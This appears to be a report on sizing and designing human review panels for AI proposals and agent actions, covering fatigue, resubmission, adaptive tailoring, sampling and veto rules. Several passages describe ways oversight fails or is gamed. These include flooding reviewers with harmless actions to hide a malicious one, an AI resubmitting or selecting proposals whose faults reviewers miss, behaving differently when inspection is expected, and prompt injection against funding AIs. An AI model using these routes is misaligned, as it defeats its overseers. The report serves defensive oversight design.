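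Some members of the larger panel will therefore skim. Their random votes make even splits more common, which makes reading worthwhile again for the others. If all the reviewers behave alike, they settle on a probability of reading at which the gain is exactly three points:

| Panel size | Chance that each reviewer reads carefully | Correct majority | Correct majority if everyone read |
|---|---|---|---|
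| 5 | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 9 | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| 15 | 54% | 81% | 95% |
| 21 | 32% | 72% | 97% |
| 27 | 13% | 60% | 99% |
| 29 or more | 0% | 50% | 99% or more |

On a panel of 29, a reviewer's vote changes the result only if the other 28 split evenly. Even if the others vote by coin toss, an even split is too unlikely to justify reading the proposal, so nobody reads it and the panel's decision is random.

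The collapse depends on people voting when they haven't read the proposal. *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) responds to this kind of pessimism with a model in which members share the information they have gathered and the committee uses it to make the best decision it can, so uninformed members add no noise. Koriyama and Szentes proved that any committee larger than the best size does better than one two members below the best size, even after counting the effort of gathering information. Organisers who take this into account would worry much less about making a panel slightly too big.

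A secret yes/no ballot is closer to the model with coin tosses, although letting people abstain would bring it closer to Koriyama and Szentes's model. Many people also read carefully out of duty or because it's their job, so a real panel of 29 is unlikely to do as badly as the table suggests. But the risk of careless reading is a good reason to prefer nine people with time to read over 27 without it.

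### Can more requests make people less safe?

More reviewing also uses up the attention that later requests need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a simulation. An AI guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low-risk ones proceed and sends the others to a person. That person catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds their capacity. After that,

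reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

until it reaches a floor of 20%. If the guard sends too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself. If it sends too many, the tired reviewer approves them.

With a capacity of 25, the best policy in the simulation sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and the best share is below 100% because of that assumption. The simulation shows that sending fewer actions to a reviewer can stop more of the dangerous ones, but it doesn't show where the limit lies for any real reviewer.

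An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, if the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, putting 50 of them before the malicious one gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer catches the malicious action because they are still fresh when it arrives.

A panel can use up its reviewers' attention very quickly. Suppose 15 reviewers each follow Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, and the dangerous requests are spread evenly among 125. If all 15 vote on every request, each person's reliability falls below one half after the fiftieth, and the majority then misses almost every dangerous request. Overall, the panel catches about 40% of the dangerous requests, while a single person reviewing all 125 would catch about 48%. If the 15 reviewers instead divided the requests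 evenly, with one reviewer for each, nobody would see more than nine and they would catch every dangerous request.

That last result is too optimistic because it depends on the assumption that fresh reviewers never make mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Dividing up the work prevents fatigue, but it doesn't make reviewers more accurate when they start.

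The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Among other measures, it recommends rotating the people who do the oversight. A lottery does this automatically if the population is large. If the cooperative puts 200 proposals a day to panels of 15, it needs 3,000 votes a day, so each of the 10,000 members votes about twice a week. With a pool of only 100 reviewers, each would vote 30 times a day, which exceeds the limit in the example with a capacity of 25. Rotation wouldn't remove the prevalence effect, though, because a member who votes twice a week and has never seen a bad proposal has little reason to expect one.

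## What changes when an AI supplies proposals in a stream?

A panel that picks the wrong side 5% of the time does so about 50 times in 1,000 votes, and an AI that submits proposals all day can reach 1,000 votes quickly. The AI can also adjust its proposals based on earlier votes and resubmit a rejected one until some panel accepts it. Panel sizes calculated for a single vote don't account for accumulated errors, adjusted proposals or resubmissions.

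### How errors add up

The number of mismatches that panels of 67 produce depends on how close the votes are. Over 1,000 proposals, the panels would pick the wrong side about 50 times if every proposal split the members 60–40, and about 200 times if every proposal split them 55–45. If only 50 of the proposals split 60–40 and the rest split 80–20 or wider, the panels would pick the wrong side two or three times.

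Sometimes even that is too many, and the organisers want 95% confidence that all 1,000 decisions match the population. The *union bound* tells them how. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The sum can be too high, since it counts a day with two mismatches twice, but it can't be too low, whether or not the mismatches are related. So the organisers can divide the 5% equally and allow each vote a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%. The Hoeffding formula then gives

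n = ln(1000/0.05) / (2 × 0.10²) = 9.90/0.02 ≈ 495

reviewers per proposal at a margin of 0.10, compared with 150 for a single vote. The exact binomial calculation gives 371 instead of 67. Making the promise about 1,000 decisions instead of one therefore takes a panel three to six times as large, because the number of decisions enters only through its logarithm.

The number of votes grows much faster, since every proposal needs its own votes. Reviewers in the invoice experiment who saw linked evidence took about 33 seconds per request. At that speed, panels of 67 would spend about 620 hours on 1,000 proposals, and panels of 371 would spend about 3,400 hours. Spread over all 10,000 members of the cooperative, 620 hours is less than four minutes each, but few organisations can have everyone take part. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds"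 of important security decisions a day. If one developer's agent sent 200 requests a day to panels of 67, reviewing them would take 15 people working full time.

Many proposals also take longer than 33 seconds to review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of an AI tool for checking court cases, reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case. At four minutes a vote, the total rises from 620 hours to about 4,500.

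Stopping early helps a lot if most votes are lopsided. With the lead-by-8 rule and opinions as one-sided as the token votes described earlier, 1,000 proposals would take about 80 hours at 33 seconds a vote. Organisers who still can't keep up need to decide what happens to proposals that nobody reaches. In the court study's simulation, participants had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they hadn't finished as satisfied, a default that would approve AI proposals nobody had reviewed.

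### A new panel each time, or one standing panel?

The organisers can draw a fresh panel for every proposal or let one standing panel vote on them all. If the proposals are fixed before the lottery, the union bound covers both arrangements. Brustle and colleagues prove a general version for a standing panel. They describe each person by a list of *features*, each a number between 0 and 1, and show that the size a random panel needs to resemble the population on every feature at once grows with the logarithm of the number of features. In the cooperative, each feature would be a member's vote on one proposal, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

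Their theorem covers the whole spread of a feature's values, for which they use a measure called the Wasserstein distance. For yes/no votes this is just the gap between the panel's approval share and the population's. They note that Hoeffding's inequality is then enough, so the panel sizes are the ones from the union bound:

| Proposals, fixed in advance | Panel size at margin 0.10 | Total votes | Time for each member of a standing panel |
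|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 33 seconds |
| 10 | 265 | 2,650 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 381 | 38,100 | 55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 496 | 496,000 | 9 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 841 | 841 million | 9,200 hours |

A standing panel reduces recruitment and training, but it doesn't reduce the number of votes needed. A panel of 841 people would be enough for a million proposals, but each member would have to review proposals full time for more than four years, and fatigue would make the calculation irrelevant long before they finished.

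The number of mismatches can also vary much more with a standing panel than with fresh panels, even though the average is the same. Suppose the same 6,000 members are in the majority on all 1,000 proposals, perhaps because every proposal involves the same dispute about spending. With a fresh panel of 67 each time, the cooperative gets about 48 mismatches, and almost certainly between 28 and 68. With a standing panel of 67, it has a 95% chance of no mismatches and a 5% chance of 1,000. If opinions on the different proposals are unrelated, the two arrangements produce much the same number of mismatches.

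Whether the risk of a standing panel is acceptable depends on what its mistakes would do. Occasional mismatches with the majority in a long series of small decisions are usually tolerable, but a year of decisions that all go against the majority could break up the cooperative. A standing panel is also easier to lobby, because everyone knows whom to approach. Drawing a new panel every day or week is a reasonable compromise.

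### Can votes on some proposals settle others?

Reviewers could save far more time if their votes on some proposals also decided similar ones that nobody had reviewed. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) uses statistical learning theory to work out when this is possible. In its model, each piece of data is one randomly chosen person's view on one randomly chosen issue. The organisers have a set of candidate rules, each of which gives an answer on every issue, including issues that weren't sampled. They pick the rule that agrees with the most sampled views.

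Suppose the candidate rules have the form "approve any purchase below a certain price", and the cooperative is choosing among 100 possible prices. For one rule fixed in advance, the Hoeffding bound limits how far its agreement with the sampled votes can stray from its agreement with the members in general. A union bound over the 100 rules, with errors in both directions, gives

votes = ln(2 × 100/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,660

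to measure every rule to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The rule that looks best may then be five points worse than it looked, and the truly best one may have looked five points too bad, so the chosen rule is at most ten points below the best of the 100. At 33 seconds a vote this takes about 15 hours, however many purchases the AI proposes afterwards.

An infinite set of possible rules can't be counted this way, so Qiu uses the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of issues on which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Price limits have a VC dimension of one, because no limit approves a $500 purchase and rejects a $100 one. The required number of votes grows slightly faster than the VC dimension. If the rules may contain a separate exception for every proposal, the VC dimension is as large as the number of proposals,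 and votes on some of them don't help predict the answers on the rest. Qiu's formula contains an unspecified constant, so it gives the growth in the number of votes but not the number to collect.

The guarantee also covers only the average over issues. A price limit might match the members' decisions on 95% of purchases and still approve a cheap tool that leaks their data. Qiu lets the organisers sample important issues more often, so that mistakes on them count for more when choosing the rule. But even the best of the 100 rules may be poor, and the whole method assumes that future proposals resemble the sampled ones.

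### When the AI learns from the votes

The calculations for a standing panel assume that nobody chose the proposals with that panel's opinions in mind. An AI that sees how the panel votes and writes its next proposals accordingly breaks this assumption, even if it means well.

Suppose an AI is redesigning the cooperative's website and has 21 either/or choices to make, such as whether the menu goes on the left or the right. The members are evenly divided on every choice, and a person's taste on one doesn't predict their taste on another. The AI asks a standing panel of 15 members about each choice and builds the site from the 21 winning options. On average, nine of the 15 panelists are on the winning side, so each panelist gets their way on about 60% of the choices, while every other member gets their way on about half.

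The AI now proposes adopting the finished site. Changing websites is a nuisance, so people approve only if they agree with at least 12 of the 21 choices. About 71% of the panel would approve, but only 33% of the cooperative's members would. The panel would therefore probably adopt a site that two thirds of the members would reject, even though the lottery was fair and everyone voted honestly. A newly drawn panel of 15 would approve it only about 9% of the time.

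Statisticians call this the problem of *adaptive data analysis*. Machine learning developers set aside some data, called a holdout set, to test a model trained on the rest. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the test stops working if developers keep adjusting the model to the test results. Later versions of the model depend on the holdout data, so the data is no longer an independent sample for testing them. The website panel serves as a holdout set, and the AI has used it 21 times.

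The damage is visible on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Entrants can submit many models, which the site scores on the same hidden test data. At the end, it scores the best entries on new data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reports that comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting, meaning that the models fit the reused data better than they fit new data.

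According to the same paper, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions when the questions are fixed in advance, as in the table above. When questions depend on earlier answers, it can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions if the analyst sees plain averages. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states that, in the worst case, reusing one sample is no better than splitting it and using a new piece for each question. In that case, using a standing panel of 496 for 1,000 adaptive proposals would be less reliable than using one new reviewer per proposal.

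That is the worst case, and an AI that learns from votes may just be learning what the members want. If 70% of the members preferred the menu on the left, the panel's vote would be good evidence of that preference, and the AI should use it. The problem arises when the AI learns from the part of each vote that reflects only who happened to be on the panel.

### Limiting what the AI can learn about a panel

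The simplest protection is to draw the panel after the proposal is final. The panel is then a random sample with respect to the proposal, even if earlier votes shaped its text. The organisers don't need to draw a new panel for every proposal if the AI adjusts its approach only occasionally. If it takes the votes into account once a month, a new panel of 496 each month can cover 1,000 proposals a year with 5,952 people. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives a more elaborate method, in which the sample also grows with the number of rounds of adjustment, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of questions.

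Publishing less about each vote also helps. Dwork and colleagues show this by counting the proposals the AI could submit next. If the AI has learned only k yes/no verdicts from a panel, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of verdicts, and each leads to one next proposal. A union bound over these proposals covers whichever one the AI submits. In the website example, 21 verdicts allow 2²¹ possible sites, about two million. A panel of about 310 would be large enough to reject every unpopular one with 95% confidence, so the cooperative could have reused that panel safely.

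At a margin of 0.10, every published verdict adds about 35 people to the required panel, so 1,000 verdicts add about 35,000, more than three times the cooperative's membership. But if nearly all the verdicts are approvals, they carry little information. If the organisers retire a panel after its fifth rejection, 1,000 proposals can produce at most 1,000⁵ possible sequences of verdicts instead of 2^1000, and a panel of about 2,200 is enough. Dwork and colleagues use this reasoning in a method they call SparseValidate.

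Their other method, Thresholdout, could be applied with two panels. The AI can see every vote of an open panel and use them without limit. The organisers keep a second panel hidden and compare the two panels' approval shares on each proposal. If the shares are close, the organisers tell the AI only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the organisers give it the hidden panel's share with a little random noise added, and count the disagreement towards a fixed limit. Once they reach the limit, they need a new hidden panel.

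The noise gives *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single person's vote changes the published results by much. If an AI can't work out how individuals voted, it can't tailor its proposals to those people. According to the 2014 paper, adding noise to every answer can make the required sample grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, instead of with the number itself. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved these bounds and extended them to more kinds of questions. The cooperative could copy the two-panel design, but the constants in the proof of Thresholdout would require well over a million people to measure approval to within ten percentage points.

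### Submitting a proposal until it passes

Drawing a fresh panel for each submission stops an AI from exploiting one panel's tastes, but it also gives a rejected proposal another chance to pass by luck. Suppose 45% of the pool from which panels are drawn supports a proposal. A random panel of 15 passes it about 35% of the time. If the AI can submit it to up to five panels, the chance that all five reject it is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so it passes about 88% of the time.

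| Panel size | Passes on one try | Passes within five tries | Passes within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35% | 88% | 99% |
| 67 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 269 | 5% | 23% | 40% |

Resubmission makes only wrongful approvals more likely, because a rejected proposal can return any number of times and needs to pass just once. People resubmit proposals too, but a person needs time and some persistence to write a fifth version, while an AI can produce it in seconds.

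AI companies have benefited from something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that a company could gain even if its variants were identical, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high.

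The remedy is to count all versions of a proposal as one decision with one failure probability. If the AI may submit up to five versions and the organisers accept a 5% risk overall, each version gets 1%. At a 60–40 split, that takes 133 reviewers per vote instead of 67. If the number of versions is unlimited, the organisers can allow 2.5% for the first version and halve the allowance for each later one, as in the repeated sampling rounds described earlier. By the Hoeffding formula, the first panel needs 185 people and each later panel needs about 35 more than the one before. These sizes protect against proposals that at least 60% of the members oppose, but the AI would still gain from resubmitting proposals with a closer split.

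If the versions hardly differ, the organisers can also combine the votes from all the panels. Five panels of 15 then count as one panel of 75, which lowers the chance of approving a proposal with 45% support from 88% to about 19%.

Somebody other than the AI has to decide what counts as a new version. If reviewers reject a database change because it has no backup, the change should be reviewed again if the AI adds a backup, but not if it only rewrites the summary. The organisers can ask for a list of differences and treat a proposal as new only if it addresses an objection that reviewers raised.

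Counting submissions doesn't reveal selection that happens beforehand. An AI could write 100 drafts, predict how reviewers would vote on each and submit only the most promising. This is harmless, and even useful, if the predictions track what informed reviewers would want. If they track what reviewers tend to overlook, the AI will submit the drafts whose faults are hardest to see, and a larger panel won't help.

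### Checking a sample of the outputs

When an AI produces more than people can review, reviewers can inspect a random sample and judge the rest by it. Manufacturers call this *acceptance sampling*. It can show how often the AI fails, but it doesn't stop failures in the outputs nobody inspected.

Suppose reviewers inspect 300 randomly chosen outputs and find nothing wrong. If a share f of all outputs were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be (1 − f)^300. This falls to 5% when

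f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the organisers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is three divided by the number of outputs inspected.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad output they see. If they recognise only a share d, the formula gives an upper limit on d × f instead of f. At the 13.6% detection rate of the testers who approved dangerous commands, 300 clean reviews show only that the failure rate is below 0.99%/0.136, or about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 2,200 clean reviews. At the 76% detection rate of the reviewers who saw linked evidence, 300 clean reviews give a limit of 1.3%, so better evidence again helps more than extra reviewing.

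The organisers can measure the detection rate by mixing known bad outputs into the sample, much as Anthropic's research vendor swapped one prompt in each session for a dangerous command. They need a fair number of these planted failures. If reviewers catch 14 of 100, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, and the limit on the failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 13%. The planted failures should also resemble real ones, since reviewers may catch obvious fakes but miss real failures.

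*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends another test for reviewers of AI agents. The organisation takes a sample of completed work and asks the reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. It then measures how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take. A reviewer who can't explain what an agent did probably wouldn't have noticed if it had done something wrong.

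Reviewers also raise false alarms. Those with linked evidence refused 14% of good requests, so they would flag about 43 of 300 good outputs, and someone would have to investigate all 43 before reporting that nothing was wrong. Reviewers may also disagree about which outputs are failures. In Turan's study, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52), and Turan concludes that such actions have no single correct safety label. A claimed failure rate of 1% therefore depends a good deal on who judged the outputs. The organisers can reduce this dependence by sending disputed outputs to a panel.

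The AI must also be unable to tell which outputs people will inspect, so the organisers should choose the sample after the AI has produced the outputs. Otherwise, 300 clean reviews might show only how the AI behaves when it expects inspection.

### Drift and rare disasters

A sample of an AI's outputs may not represent later ones, because the AI may behave differently after its developer updates the model or users give it new kinds of work. Reid and colleagues point out that the behaviour of several agents working together can keep changing because each adapts to the others, and that some failures take time to emerge and spread. A sample from the first week may not include those failures.

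Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, reviewers inspect ten of them, and an update raises the failure rate from almost zero to 5%. Reviewers who recognise every failure will find the first one after two days on average. If they recognise only 13.6% of failures, they will need about 15 days, during which about 700 bad outputs will go through. Organisers who average the new reviews with several months of clean ones may take even longer to react. It's safer to restart the count after every known change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and to inspect more outputs for the first few days.

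Sampling is least useful for rare, severe failures. If one output in 10,000 would wipe a customer database, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews that find no such failure, or roughly 280 hours at 33 seconds each. If reviewers detect only 13.6% of these failures, it takes about 220,000 reviews and 2,000 hours.

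If people review an AI's actions only afterwards, they may be too late to prevent serious damage, such as the deletion of a database. Organisers can instead sort outputs by the damage they could do, review every irreversible action before it happens, and sample the rest afterwards. They also need to check the sorting, because a dangerous action placed in the harmless group will probably escape review. To do this, they can draw part of the sample from that group and look for actions that don't belong there.

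### Juries that score competing AIs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours using human judgments on a sample to choose among many AIs. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reported that in September 2025 he warned against letting an AI allocate funding by itself, because applicants would hide instructions wherever the AI might read them, telling it to hand over all the money. He preferred an open market in which anyone can enter a model and a human jury spot-checks the results.

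Deep Funding, a project that Buterin inspired, applies the idea to open-source software. Programs rely on other programs, and the project tries to work out what share of the credit, and therefore the funding, each one deserves. Gitcoin, which funds such software, describes a network of 40,000 links between programs, far too many for people to evaluate. A jury studies a random sample of the links in detail, while competing AI models assign a weight to every link. The models that best match the jury on the sampled links win prizes, which totaled $25,000 for one round. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a later version in which bots and traders bet on the value that a jury would give each program.

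The entrants don't know which links the jury will study, so they have to do well on all of them. If each jury verdict were a yes or no, the calculation for comparing 100 models would be the same as for 100 price limits. About 1,660 verdicts would be enough to measure every model's agreement with the jury to within five percentage points. With 15 jurors per link, that is about 25,000 votes instead of the 600,000 needed to cover the whole network. The organisers have to keep the sampled links secret until the entries are final, or entrants could tune their models to those links, as entrants do on Kaggle.

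Random checks are unlikely to catch the attack that worried Buterin. If an applicant manipulates the models' answer on a single link, a sample of 1,660 has only a 4% chance of including that link. His version therefore also lets anyone trigger a spot check, so a rival who notices a suspicious payment can send it to the jury. Competition between models also helps, because hidden instructions that manipulate one may not work on the others.

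The scores measure agreement with the jury, so the winning model will repeat any consistent juror mistake across all 40,000 links. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of collecting jurors' judgments for one Deep Funding round, reports problems with jurors' incentives and describes an AI-based model that its author built to help them vote. If jurors rely on such a model, the competition partly rewards entries for agreeing with another AI.

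## Should a simple majority decide?

A panel of nine reviewers with good evidence will approve fewer bad proposals if four objections are enough to reject one, instead of a majority of five, but it will also reject more good ones. The best threshold depends on how often reviewers recognise bad proposals, how often they object to good ones and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How many objections should stop a proposal?

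Let t be the number of objections that stops a proposal. In a panel of nine, a simple majority means t = 5, and t = 1 gives every reviewer a veto. Let d be the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. If reviewers judge independently, the binomial formula gives the chance of each mistake:

chance of missing a bad proposal = Σ C(n, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(n − k), for k from 0 to t − 1

chance of refusing a good proposal = Σ C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k), for k from t to n

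In the invoice experiment, reviewers with linked evidence had a detection rate of 75.8% and a false-alarm rate of 14.2%. At those rates, a nine-person panel deciding by simple majority misses 4.3% of bad proposals and refuses 0.4% of good ones. If four objections are enough to refuse a proposal, the panel misses 0.8% of bad proposals and refuses 2.8% of good ones. If three are enough, it misses 0.1% and refuses 12.4%.

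If reviewers are independent, the share who object on a very large panel is close to d for a bad proposal and close to a for a good one. Any threshold between a and d will therefore separate good from bad if the panel is large enough. A simple majority works only if one half lies between them. For example, a majority vote fails if reviewers reject 13.6% of bad proposals and 3% of good ones, but a large enough panel of them could still tell the two apart if objections from about 7% of reviewers were enough to stop a proposal.

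### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a share b of proposals is bad and a miss costs c times as much as a wrongful refusal. The expected cost per proposal, measured in wrongful refusals, is

b × c × (chance of a miss) + (1 − b) × (chance of a refusal)

The organisers can calculate this for every t and choose the smallest. They can also find the answer from the odds that a proposal is bad, which start at b to 1 − b. Each objection multiplies the odds by d/a and each approval multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − a). Refusing is cheaper when the final odds multiplied by c exceed one, so the best t is the first whole number at or above

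[ln((1 − b)/(b × c)) + n × ln((1 − a)/(1 − d))] / ln(d(1 − a)/(a(1 − d)))

Suppose 5% of proposals are bad and nine reviewers have linked evidence. A proposal with five objections then has a 59% chance of being bad. With four objections the chance is only 7%, and with three it is 0.4%. Stopping a proposal on four objections is worthwhile if approving a bad proposal does more than 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Stopping it on three is worthwhile only if approving a bad one does about 250 times as much harm.

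The formula gives exactly a simple majority if reviewers are equally good at recognising good and bad proposals and if c = (1 − b)/b, which is 19 when 5% of proposals are bad. Few organisations will meet both conditions, but a simple majority may still be close to the best rule.

The harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. When the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm means one retry. If refusing a proposal means abandoning a month of work, the organisers should require more objections before refusing it.

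These calculations are about catching bad proposals. If the vote is meant to show what the population wants, a lower threshold for stopping a proposal gives the minority extra power. If four objections are enough to stop a proposal, a panel of nine would reject about 52% of proposals that 60% of members support. The cooperative could put two questions on the ballot, such as "Would this change put customer data at risk?" and "Do you want this change?" A few yes votes on the first question could stop the proposal, and a majority would decide the second.

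### What a veto costs

If a single objection stops a proposal, the panel catches a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a 95% chance that someone objects takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.136) = 20.5

or 21 reviewers. But 21 people also have 21 chances to object to a good action. If each wrongly rejects 3% of good actions, the panel blocks 1 − 0.97²¹, or about 47% of them.

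The 3% false-alarm rate is only an illustration. It is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject, and some of those rejections were presumably right. At a rate of 1%, the veto would still block 19% of good actions. At 3%, if ten in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, it would stop nine or ten of them along with about 468 good ones.

Requiring more objections lowers the number of good actions blocked, but the panel then has to be larger to catch the same share of dangerous ones:

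| Objections needed | Reviewers for a 95% chance of catching a dangerous command | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 47% |
| 2 | 33 | 26% |
| 3 | 45 | 15% |
| 5 | 65 | 5% |

Changing the threshold makes inattentive reviewers usable in principle. But a 65-person panel that required five objections to block an action would still block about one good action in 22, and no organisation could call on that many people for every command.

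The figure of 21 also assumes that every dangerous command is equally easy to spot. If each reviewer had a 25% chance of spotting a command from the easier half and a 2.2% chance of spotting one from the harder half, the average would still be 13.6%, but 21 reviewers together would catch only 69% of the commands.

Anthropic's counts suggest that commands do differ in this way. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, its automated check caught 937 and missed 116. Testers rejected 137 (15%) of those it caught but only six (5%) of those it missed, so they did worst where human review was most needed. At a 5% detection rate, a panel needs nearly 60 reviewers for a 95% chance that at least one objects.

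A veto also lets one stubborn person block any proposal. If 5% of members would object to anything the AI proposed, a random panel of 21 would include at least one of them 66% of the time. The organisers can reduce this problem by sending a proposal to a second panel when someone objects, instead of rejecting it.

### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act includes a veto of this kind for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* forbids an organisation using such a system from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If either declines, the organisation can't act.

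This rule doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk group that includes these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

Here a bad proposal is a false match. No study in this report measured how well people check such matches, so this example uses the rates from the invoice experiment. At those rates, one checker would catch 76% of false matches and two would catch 94%, but two would also reject 26% of true matches, compared with 14% for one. The extra rejections may be acceptable if a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation.

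This calculation depends heavily on the word "separately". If the second checker simply copied the first checker's answer half the time, the pair would catch 85% of false matches instead of 94%. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Such colleagues may share the same training and the same trust in the software. An organisation can at least hide each person's answer from the other until both have decided.

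The requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can do a person serious harm, so this exception may remove the second check where it would be most valuable.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses a rule that depends on who agrees as well as how many. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm tries to separate the note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. In a simplified form, the model is

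rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. If only raters with similar viewpoints like a note, the algorithm attributes most of the note's support to their shared viewpoint and keeps its helpfulness score low. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a high score means that raters with diverse viewpoints find the note helpful.

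Suppose 80 raters come from one political camp and 20 from the other. One note appeals to 95% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, so 78 raters like it. A second note appeals to 70% of each camp, so 70 like it. A simple count favours the first note. If we instead estimate how likely a rater halfway between the camps is to like each note, we get about 53% for the first and 70% for the second.

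Requiring support from both camps helps when they have different blind spots, because one camp may reject a claim that the other accepts too readily. It doesn't prevent mistakes that both camps make.

The rule can also suppress accurate notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear.

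Most notes never get a verdict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, used data from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones were shown to all users. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes succeeded. Together, these figures imply that raters reached a verdict on about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes.

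Each note that went on display took 304 ratings if an AI wrote it and 908 if a person did, including the ratings spent on failed notes. The system can tolerate undecided notes because they don't appear, but an organisation with a queue of software changes couldn't leave four fifths of them undecided.

The comparison between AI and human writers depends on which notes researchers include. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, 13.07% of the AI's notes reached general display, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. "Not helpful" verdicts went to 1.12% of the AI's notes and 4.13% of the human notes. The AI tended to submit its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The human notes in this test did twice as well as the average human note in R Street's data, so the two studies probably compared different kinds of notes.

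AI writing has grown quickly since then. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the daily number of notes on general display rose by 86% from September 2025, when AI writers arrived, to September 2026. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced half of the displayed notes with 22% of the ratings. It predicts which notes will fail and withdraws them, sometimes after three ratings.

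X also limits how many notes AI writers can submit. A writer's score is its number of helpful notes minus its number of unhelpful ones, divided by its total, excluding notes that have had little chance to collect ratings. A writer that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500. The cooperative could do the same to protect its reviewers' time, but an AI would then have a stronger incentive to learn what reviewers like, so the organisers would need to check some approved proposals independently.

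Copying the voting rule would be harder, because a panel of nine drawn by lottery may contain only one or two people from the smaller camp, and the organisers need a record of past votes to know who usually disagrees with whom. Requiring support from both camps also makes more sense for divisive policies than for a command whose safety is a question of fact.

### Screening before people vote

If software can settle the clear cases, reviewers can spend longer on the rest. An early version of Anthropic's automated check had two stages. A fast filter screened each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. A slower stage then reasoned about each flagged action, and the check blocked the action only if both stages had judged that it should be blocked.

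This is like requiring two objections instead of one. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, or from about 850 actions to 40. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full check could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

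In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. The user can settle this kind of question in seconds, unlike a panel of strangers, so cases of unclear consent should go to the user. A panel should judge actions that would affect many people.

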